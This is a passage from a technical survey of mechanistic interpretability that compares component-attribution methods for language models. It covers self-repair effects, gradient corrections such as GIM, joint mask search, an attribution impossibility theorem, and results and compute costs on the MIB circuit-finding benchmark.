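| Shapley value | gain of 1 if added first, 0 if added second | 1/2 |
| Regression, each component kept with probability $p$ | $1 - p$ | between 0 and 1 |

The regression score is the average output when $a$ is present minus the average output when $a$ is absent. The first average is 1, and the second is $p$ because the output then equals $b$, so the score is $1 - p$. This is 0.1 if each component stays in 90% of runs and 0.9 if it stays in 10% of them. Averaging the score over all values of $p$ gives 1/2, the Shapley value. The removal rate determines how much credit duplicates receive. At COAR's removal rates, two perfect duplicates would score roughly 0.025 to 0.1 each.

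A component's share of the output can depend on how the network arranges the calculation, as with You and colleagues' product of three inputs. If the network computes $a + b - ab$ and the rule splits the product evenly, each component gets 1/2. If it computes the same function as $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$, the rule assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and both components get nothing.

No choice of scores avoids the problem. The interaction term from activation patching is −1 for this circuit, but it is zero for any prediction that adds one number per component to a constant. The absolute errors of such a prediction across the four possible states therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

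Removal experiments also give the same results for a duplicate and a backup. Suppose $b$ writes nothing while $a$ is intact and writes 1 when $a$ is removed, and the output is their sum. Switching the two components on and off gives the same four outputs as before, so the removal, restoration, regression and Shapley scores are unchanged. But in an ordinary run $a$ now writes the entire output, so direct logit attribution assigns a share of 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to look at what each component writes before and after the removal.

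### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its values on 15 other prompts. If later layers only built on earlier ones, this replacement should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it lowered the logit by less.

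Two responses accounted for the difference. After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than it had before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect best predicted the amount of compensation at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

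Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla also compensates in this way but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause.

The late MLPs' response is a cancellation between direct and indirect effects rather than a takeover. If an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one that reads it subtracts 0.7, removing the early one lowers the logit by only 0.3. This small removal effect is arguably a better score than the direct effect of 1.0, because the later component cancels 0.7 of the early one's contribution in ordinary runs. In a takeover, the component's whole contribution reaches the output in ordinary runs, so the removal effect understates it.

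Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. On a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B, replacing a head's output with its value on unrelated text often lowered the correct token's logit by much less than the head's direct effect. Many late heads in other models behaved the same way. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

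Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which scales up the shorter residual stream that a removal usually leaves, as in the earlier example of direct logit attribution. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the removal, and later components write the same as before, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

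If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit of 10, and removing it rescales the remaining 9.5 by a ratio of just 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text, and in all cases when it was replaced with zero. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda had to cap extreme values and treat the figure as only a rough indication.

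Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons that subtracted less after the removal. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so researchers can't reuse one list of a head's backups across prompts.

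Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring effects. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top of a ranking even after losing half their measured effect. Components near the cut-off may still be wrongly included or excluded, and a component disappears from the ranking if the model fully compensates for its removal.

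### Recent measurements

In *Through the Looking Glass* (September 2026), Oskin measured how much of a predicted drop in the target logit the rest of a model recovers. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and treated each of its 46,080 MLP neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's output before the output matrix) as a component. Direct logit attribution predicts that removing a set of components will lower the target logit by the sum of their contributions. Removing the top 4, 16 and 64 components at the predicted position lowered it by 42%, 50% and 47% of that sum, so the rest of the model recovered about half the predicted drop in each case.

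Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, whose computations change after the removal. But the final normalisation also inflates the raw target logit used in the measurement, so an unknown part of the recovered half is probably due to rescaling.

The same model often had more than one way to reach an answer. Oskin searched for small sets of components that still produced the predicted token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The median set had eight members, while eight random components never did so in any of 115 predictions. When two searches for the same prediction started from different points, the sets they found shared on average 31% of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs shared none. These sets are alternatives, like $a$ and $b$ in the OR circuit, and a list with one score per component can't show that.

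Setting all other components to zero also removes those that make the answer less likely, so a set that is sufficient under those conditions may not be the set the intact model relies on.

Layers also partly cancel each other's output even in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer changed its correction roughly in proportion.

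In these families, a layer's direct share therefore overstates how much of its contribution remains at the output. The pattern was absent in GPT-2. Researchers have developed and tested many scoring methods on that model, so results from it may not apply to other models. GPT-2 does show self-repair in other ways, including through its backup heads.

### Repair inside the softmax

Self-repair can also happen within a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three token positions. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first position's attention score (the number that enters the softmax) moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only removing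 the first two positions' scores together moves the weight to the third position and changes the output to 0.

The derivative vanishes for the same reason. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, let $a_j$ be its score before the softmax, and let $g_j$ be the derivative of the output logit $z$ with respect to $s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

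Positions with similar values have similar $g$, so these terms nearly cancel in the derivative, and positions with different values have almost no attention weight. The derivative is therefore close to zero even when $g_j$ is large, so the queries and keys that direct attention to these positions receive almost no credit.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), leaves the forward pass alone and changes three rules in the backward pass:

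1. At each softmax, recompute the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which means halving the scores first, and take the derivative there. This makes the weights more even, so positions with different values count for more.
2. Treat the normalisation scale as a constant, which ignores repair by rescaling.
3. Halve the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two factors in gated MLPs.

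The last two rules also appear in relevance propagation, but the first is new. With scores of 6, 6 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the derivative of the output with respect to the first score is 0.0006. A temperature of 2 raises it tenfold, to 0.006. Lowering both of the large scores to 0 would reduce the output by 0.33, but the new derivatives give an estimate of only 0.07, so in this case the rule corrects only part of the underestimate.

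To test the changed softmax rule on real models, Edin and colleagues selected influential attention weights where at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and nearly equal derivatives. In Llama 3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The rule matched the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

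This evidence establishes that the effect exists, but it is weaker evidence of how much the effect matters. The cases were selected because the theory predicts repair in them, and Edin and colleagues had chosen the softmax rule because it approximated joint removal well. They also dropped each rule in turn and tested the resulting scores for input words on five models and six datasets. One test measures how far the prediction falls when the top-scoring words are removed. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the fall was 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the softmax rule, 0.55 without the constant scale and 0.36 without the halving. Most of GIM's advantage on that test therefore came from the two older rules. They expected the pattern to carry over to circuits but did not run the same comparison there.

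GIM also estimates a different quantity from attribution patching. Edin and colleagues use an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone would not have saved the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither caused the death. GIM is meant to approximate the effect of stopping both. This may be why Zhang and Wang, who judged GIM by the effects of replacing single heads, found it less accurate than plain attribution patching.

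The right target depends on the intervention. It is the joint effect if replacing an early head changes both attention scores, and the single effect if the replacement changes only one. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM always assumes both scores change, because it is impractical to trace which scores an early component affects in a deep network.

### Searching for sets of components

A more direct solution is to stop scoring components singly and look for the set with the largest joint effect. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, state the problem as

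$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \ell(m) \quad \text{with at most } S \text{ components replaced}$$

where $m_i = 1$ means that component $i$ takes its value from the contrasting prompt and $\ell$ measures the resulting change in behaviour. Trying every set is impossible. GPT-2 small alone has about $10^{19}$ different sets of 14 heads.

Their algorithm is a form of mask learning. It lets each $m_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and minimises

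$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i)$$

The first term falls as the joint effect grows, and stays in a manageable range even when $\ell$ has no upper limit. The second is the usual sparsity penalty. The third is largest at $m_i = 0.5$, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during training, so the search can try many combinations before discarding components. The search stops once no more than $S$ values exceed 0.5.

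In the two-component example, let the masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ set how much of each component is replaced, so that the output falls by $m_1 m_2$. The derivative with respect to each mask is zero when both masks are 0, which is where attribution patching computes it. When both masks are above 0, raising either one lowers the output further, so gradient descent on the masks can find the pair.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on gender bias. They replaced heads' attention weights in the prompt "The technician told the customer that she" with those from the same prompt ending in "he", then measured the relative change in the odds of a continuation that goes against the stereotype. The table compares the joint search with single-component tracing, which ranks heads by their individual effects and selects the top ones. Each cell gives the effect of replacing 10% of the heads, followed by the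 effect of replacing 40%.

| Model and dataset | Single-component tracing | Joint search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WinoBias | 0.108, 0.114 | 0.109, 0.119 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.191, 0.205 | 0.203, 0.233 |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoGender | 0.155, 0.188 | 0.159, 0.212 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WinoBias | 0.089, 0.092 | 0.090, 0.097 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WinoBias | 0.279, 0.415 | 0.752, 2.747 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WinoGender | 0.450, 0.366 | 0.366, 2.449 |

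For the GPT-2 and Qwen models, the joint search gained 1% to 6% at the smaller set size and 4% to 14% at the larger one, so separate effects were a good guide, particularly for small sets. For Llama 3.2 1B on WinoGender, however, adding more of the heads that ranked highly individually reduced the total effect from 0.450 to 0.366, while the joint search reached 2.449. The joint search was worse at 10%, so gradient descent doesn't always find the best set.

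Some of the large Llama values may come from the metric, which is a ratio of probabilities. Replacing many heads can disrupt the model and make one continuation very unlikely, which can make the ratio very large. The results show that a set of heads strongly affects the ratio, but they are weaker evidence that those heads normally produce the bias.

The search was also faster than single-component tracing, taking 1.56 minutes rather than 2.76 for GPT-2 medium on WinoGender. A greedy search, which adds whichever head helps most at each step, took nearly six hours and found slightly better sets. When the search covered heads and neurons together, it selected almost only neurons, so Yan and colleagues had to treat each layer's neurons as one component.

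### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid giving duplicates scores of zero by dividing the total between them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this has a drawback. Their theorem, from which Arora and colleagues exempt their learned ranking, covers scores for input features that are both complete, as integrated gradients are, and linear. Scores are linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

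Suppose someone uses such a score to decide which of two behaviours a model has near $x$, for example whether its output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

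A coin flip achieves equality, so a test based only on the score can't guarantee anything better than guessing. The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

The proof relies on being able to change a function far from $x$. Take one feature $t$, with the example at $t = 1$ and the baseline at $t = 0$. Completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Three functions can all score 1 but behave differently at the example. The function $f = t$ rises there. A function that follows $2t$ up to $t = 0.5$ and then stays at 1 is flat there. A function that follows $3t$ up to $t = 0.5$ and then $2 - t$ falls there.

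Components have the same problem, even with only two of them. In each row below, both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one:

| Metric | Shapley value and integrated gradients, each component | Effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|
| $(a + b)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $ab$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $a + b - ab$ | 1/2 | 0 |

Two components can each score 1/2 whether they act independently, need each other, or duplicate each other, so a researcher can't predict from the scores alone what removing one of them will do.

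The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which these scores are accurate. The ordinary gradient still reliably detects whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Running the model repeatedly with the feature changed also directly tests how the output responds. The theorem is a worst-case result over a class of models, so the scores might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed counterexamples.

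Bilodeau and colleagues looked for such an advantage and found little. Even for the simple family $f(x) = cx^n - x$, with $c$ drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on eight tabular and image datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did little better than chance. Gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. These tests used input features, so they don't show how often the same errors occur for heads and neurons in language models.

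Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the task first and then choose or build a method for it. Arora and colleagues present their learned ranking as an example, since it directly optimises a loss that the researcher states, such as preserving a behaviour with as few components as possible. This addresses the theorem well, but the ranking then applies only to the stated task. In the OR example with a budget of one component, keeping all of $a$ gives an output of 1, while keeping half of each gives 0.75. Training therefore favours keeping one component whole, and any small asymmetry can put one duplicate above the other. The resulting ranking is correct for building a small circuit but misleading for someone who wants to disable the behaviour, because they would have to remove both duplicates.

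For a small number of heads, a researcher can check for duplicates by removing heads in pairs. Testing every pair is practical in GPT-2 small, which has 10,296 pairs, but takes a lot of compute in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 523,776. Testing pairs would still miss cases where three heads are interchangeable, and GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three.

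## Which scores find the components that carry a behaviour, and at what cost

Circuit faithfulness is the share of a behaviour that survives when a researcher keeps only the top-ranked components. Papers that measured it often used their own tasks and their own replacements for the removed components, so their results were hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to hold the tasks and replacements fixed.

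### Tasks, models and a known circuit

The benchmark has four tasks:

- Indirect object identification, with 43 sentence templates.
- Arithmetic, which means adding or subtracting two numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions that the prompt itself answers, such as the colour of a box that it has just called brown.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions in an easy and a hard version.

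The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Mueller and colleagues test a model only on tasks it can do, so they test GPT-2 small only on indirect objects. They also leave Qwen and Gemma out of arithmetic, because these models write numbers one digit at a time, so the answer is often more than one token. This leaves eleven combinations of task and model.

Every prompt has a fixed contrasting prompt. In the indirect-object task, a third name such as "Bob" replaces the repeated name. In the multiple-choice tasks, the contrasting prompt changes the order or the labels of the options so that a different label is correct. Researchers find circuits on a training set, and the public leaderboard scores those circuits on a private test set. For the indirect-object task, the test set contains new names and objects. The test set for the simple multiple-choice task has only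 50 questions, so small differences in score on it mean little.

Nobody knows the right circuit in these four models, so Mueller and colleagues trained a fifth, a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer, to identify indirect objects by a circuit they had specified. They check a ranking against this known circuit using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

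### From one circuit to a score for a method

Each circuit gets a faithfulness value, the ratio defined at the start. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model and −1.0 when every component takes its contrasting value. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 then has a faithfulness of

$$f = \frac{2.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.7$$

A single value depends on how large the researcher lets the circuit be. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits of ten sizes from each ranking, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all the connections that leave it. If $k$ is the share of connections kept, the two summary scores are

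$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when small circuits perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is zero when circuits of every size behave exactly like the full model. Mueller and colleagues build the circuits for CPR from the connections with the highest signed scores, which help performance, and the circuits for CMD from those with the largest absolute scores, whether they help or harm it.

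Most of the ten circuit sizes are small, but the areas use a linear scale, so half of each area comes from circuits that keep between 50% and 100% of the connections, and circuits with less than 1% contribute less than a hundredth. A random ranking recovers almost nothing until it includes half of the connections, and then its faithfulness has to rise to 1 because the last circuit is the whole model. The area under that rise is a triangle of 0.25, so a random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

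### The first results

The table gives averages over the eleven combinations of task and model. The last column is for the model with the known circuit.

| What gets a score, and how | CMD | CPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| Connections, integrated gradients on activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Connections, attribution patching with contrasting prompts | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
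| Connections, attribution patching with means | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Output entries, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Output entries, attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Connections, information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Connections, random | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Integrated gradients on inputs (EAP-IG-inputs) had the best average on both summary scores, CPR and CMD. It beat plain attribution patching by a wide margin on CPR and slightly on CMD. It did worse than integrated gradients on activations on the known circuit, but that result comes from one small model and is weak evidence for either method.

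Scores for components did worse than scores for connections. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to how they measure circuit size, because including a component counts all of its outgoing connections, so circuits of components can't be as sparse. They also scored single entries of each component's output vector. Work on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B found that circuits of MLP output entries have to be far larger than circuits of neuron activations, so the choice of unit may account for some of the gap.

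Information flow routes, which keep a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, usually beat random rankings but not attribution patching. On indirect object identification in Gemma and Llama, they did worse than random circuits on circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better.

Contrasting prompts were a better source of replacement values than means. Li and Janson's optimal constants, which Mueller and colleagues could run on only three combinations, did about as well as means. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the CMD, where lower is better, was 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with contrasting prompts. But the CMD test replaces everything outside the circuit with contrasting values, which favours scores calculated in the same way. The AUROC does not depend on a replacement, and it reverses the order, at 0.78 for means, 0.77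 for optimal constants and 0.73 for contrasting prompts. The benchmark therefore supports using contrasting prompts to find circuits that a researcher will test with contrasting prompts, but it is weaker evidence about which replacement is best in general.

### Where exact measurement fell behind

Mueller and colleagues could measure the effect of replacing every connection only in the two smallest models. Ranking connections by measured effect gave mixed results there, although one would expect it to work better than ranking them by any estimate of that effect. Each table cell gives CMD, then CPR.

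| Score for connections | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02, 2.30 | 0.49, 1.21 | 0.36, 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03, 1.20 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03, 0.97 | 0.03, 0.98 | 0.20, 1.17 |

In GPT-2 small, exact patching was the best of these methods on both measures. On the same task in Qwen, its CMD was 0.49, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. On the known circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, well below chance. Reversing that ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72, so the scores did contain information about the circuit, but they tended to rank its parts below everything else.

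Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching takes so long that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when a circuit leaves out thousands of them at once.

Scoring each connection separately can't be the whole explanation, because attribution patching does this too and had a CMD of only 0.15 in Qwen. Considering many connections together doesn't guarantee a better result either, since uniform gradient sampling, a form of mask learning, does so and still had a CMD of 0.20 on multiple choice. Running exact and attribution patching on the same examples would show how much the smaller sample matters. Exact patching's CPR of 1.21 in Qwen was far above attribution patching's 0.26, so its scores identified helpful connections reasonably well and failed mainly when ranked by absolute size.

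Integrated gradients on inputs may do well because it takes most of its derivatives when every component is partway between its two values. This state is closer to the conditions inside a small circuit.

### Combining scores and choosing connections

An interpretability workshop held a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers the eight circuit-finding methods that three teams entered. Most of the gains came from using existing scores better rather than from defining contributions in new ways.

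One team averaged the scores from attribution patching and both versions of integrated gradients. It also trained a mask, using integrated gradients to set the starting values so that training began from a reasonable ranking. Averaging all four sets of scores worked best overall. On the public test set, according to Edin and colleagues, this combination had a CPR of 2.23 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. In Qwen, it had 1.88 compared with 1.63 for indirect objects, and 1.22 compared with 1.16 for multiple choice.

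A second team kept the same scoring method but changed how it selected connections. It recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data (bootstrapping) and discarded connections whose scores were not consistently positive or consistently negative. It then reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the connections with the most positive scores and filled the rest with those with the largest absolute scores. Finally, it used integer programming to choose the whole set of connections together instead of adding them one at a time.

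Careful selection brought the CMD for indirect objects to between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, about the same as EAP-IG-inputs. On multiple choice in Llama, however, it did much worse, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output. On the indirect-object task, this method's CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen, similar to the results of exact patching.

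Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric. They evaluated the entries on the private test set, but the baseline scores they report match the earlier public ones, so narrow wins over a baseline are not reliable. They did not compare running times. Only the second team covered most of the combinations, and the others may have lacked the time or hardware for larger models.

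### Modified gradients and learned rankings

GIM, which changes the backward pass to account for components that compensate for one another, made a larger difference. Edin and colleagues used it to score connections and reached an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. GIM did better on all eleven combinations, with one backward pass instead of five. The two methods were about equal on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is mainly better at separating helpful connections from harmful ones, a distinction that is lost in CMD because it uses absolute scores.

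Arora and colleagues then retested many methods on whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and tuned the baselines themselves. The table shows averages over twelve validation tasks, counting addition and subtraction separately. Compactness is their own measure, explained below, and a perfect score is 1.

| Score for heads and MLP blocks | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, restoring one component | 0.28 | 0.06 |
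| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights constant | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| RelP, ordinary attention derivatives | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Replacement, breaking one component | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Learned mask, random noise | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Learned mask, steepening sigmoid | 1.48 | 0.31 |
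| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The direction of patching mattered more than almost anything else. Breaking one component in a clean run ranked the components fairly well, but restoring one clean component in a contrasting run ranked them barely better than random. We would expect this if these behaviours, like the earlier AND circuit, need several components at once.

Integrated gradients did much better with ten steps than with five, the benchmark's setting. For indirect objects in Qwen, the CPR rose from 0.25, the random level, to 1.37. Thirty steps did no better than ten. For connections, ten steps raised the average only from 1.56 to 1.61, so the low number of steps does not explain GIM's lead there. GIM had no lead over integrated gradients for heads and MLP blocks. The two fixes in AtP\* changed CPR by at most 0.03 on the tasks where Arora and colleagues ran it with and without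 them.

RelP's low scores are surprising because it closely matched activation patching in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiments. The version with ordinary attention derivatives is closer to the procedure they described. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 1.41, close to the 1.55 from breaking one component at a time. In Qwen, its CPR was only 0.25, compared with 1.13 from breaking components. The benchmark uses a different contrasting prompt and a newer Qwen model than they used, so RelP's accuracy evidently did not carry over to this setting.

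Arora and colleagues also compared the rankings directly. The stronger and weaker methods largely agreed about attention heads but disagreed about MLP blocks, so comparing the methods on heads alone could miss most of the difference.

Matryoshka Attribution, which learns one ranking for circuits of every size, led by an even wider margin when it scored connections. In September 2026 it ranked first on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 46% to 343%, depending on the task and model.

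### What a high CPR rewards

A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerate the model's behaviour rather than reproduce it, since their logit differences are, on average, more than five times as large as the full model's. The method's CPR reached 10.59 on the validation set for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 because some of the model's components work against the right answer. Suppose that helpful components add 12 to the logit difference, harmful ones subtract 8 and the empty model is at zero. The full model's logit difference is then 4, while a circuit with only the helpful components has a logit difference of 12 and so a faithfulness of 3. Leaving out the harmful components makes sense for finding the components that support the behaviour, but it gives a poor account of how the whole model arrives at its output.

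CMD penalises such circuits heavily. It adds up the distance from 1 at every size, so it can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1. The circuits with a CPR of 10.59 therefore have a CMD of at least 9.6, far worse than the 0.75 of a random ranking. A researcher who wants a low CMD would have to select or train the circuits differently.

A very high faithfulness at one size can also hide failures at others. For example, a ranking's circuits might recover nothing until they contain half of the connections, where their faithfulness is 2. The rule for estimating the area gives this size a weight of 0.4 and the full model a weight of 0.25, so the CPR is 2 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.05. This is higher than the 0.999 scored by circuits that match the model exactly at all ten sizes. The leaderboard has a second column that limits the influence of extreme values by passing each score through a sigmoid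 before averaging, so a CPR of 2 becomes 0.88 and a CPR of 10 becomes 1.00.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose compactness as a further measure. At each circuit size, they count the share of examples on which the right answer still has a higher logit than the wrong one. They then average these shares over circuit size on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\ln k_{\max} - \ln k_{\min}} \int_{k_{\min}}^{k_{\max}} \text{accuracy}(k)\; d(\ln k)$$

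Going from 0.1% to 0.2% of the components now counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. No circuit of any size can score above 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.05. However, a component affects compactness only if it changes which answer has the higher logit. A circuit that restores 90% of the logit difference scores the same as one that barely puts the right answer ahead.

The choice of measure can reverse the order of the methods. These are averages for MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, over four tasks on subject-verb agreement and four on arithmetic:

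| Score for neurons | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Learned mask, steepening sigmoid | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, even budgets | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, logarithmic budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |

The learned mask scores three times as high as integrated gradients on CPR but less than half as high on compactness. Drawing small budgets more often during training gives Matryoshka Attribution the best compactness instead of the best CPR. For connections, its usual version averaged 0.83 on compactness, behind EAP-IG-inputs at 0.93.

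These shifts arise because the methods train for different objectives. In its usual form, Matryoshka Attribution maximises the logit difference across uniformly sampled circuit sizes, which is almost exactly what CPR measures on new examples. Uniform gradient sampling trains its circuits to match the full model's predictions. On the indirect-object task, it had CPRs of 0.97 and 0.98 in GPT-2 small and Qwen, and a CMD of 0.03. These results are nearly perfect for matching the full model, but they would rank the method low on a leaderboard sorted by CPR.

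A matching objective does not explain the whole lead. The two older kinds of learned mask could also train on the logit difference, and they scored 1.35 and 1.48 on heads and MLP blocks, compared with 2.06 for Matryoshka Attribution. With learning switched off, Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients. Two attention heads that earlier work had identified by other means also ranked near the top in its results for addition and subtraction in Llama. This is good evidence that it finds components that matter, but the size of its lead on CPR reflects amplification more than how much better it explains the model.

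### Compute for 1,024 heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The table shows how many passes it takes to score all of them on 100 prompt pairs. The last column counts a backward pass as two forward passes, the upper end of the usual range.

| Method | Passes for one pair | Forward, 100 pairs | Backward, 100 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 200 | 100 | 400 |
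| Integrated gradients on inputs, 5 steps | 1 + 5 forward, 5 backward | 600 | 500 | 1,600 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, 500 steps in all | 1 + 5 forward, 5 backward | 600 | 500 | 1,600 |
| Integrated gradients on activations, 5 steps | 2 + 5 × 32 forward, 5 × 32 backward | 16,200 | 16,000 | 48,200 |
| Older learned masks, 8 sizes of 3,000 steps | 1 + 240 forward, 240 backward | 24,100 | 24,000 | 72,100 |
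| Activation patching | 2 + 1,024 forward | 102,600 | 0 | 102,600 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 2 + 1,024 forward, 1 + 2 × 1,024 backward | 102,600 | 204,900 | 512,400 |
| Regression, 10 random removals per head | 10 × 1,024 forward | 1,024,000 | 0 | 1,024,000 |
| Shapley sampling, 100 random orders | 100 × 1,024 forward | 10,240,000 | 0 | 10,240,000 |

The single passes listed first in a cell record the contrasting activations and, where needed, the clean ones. GIM and RelP take the same number of passes as attribution patching.

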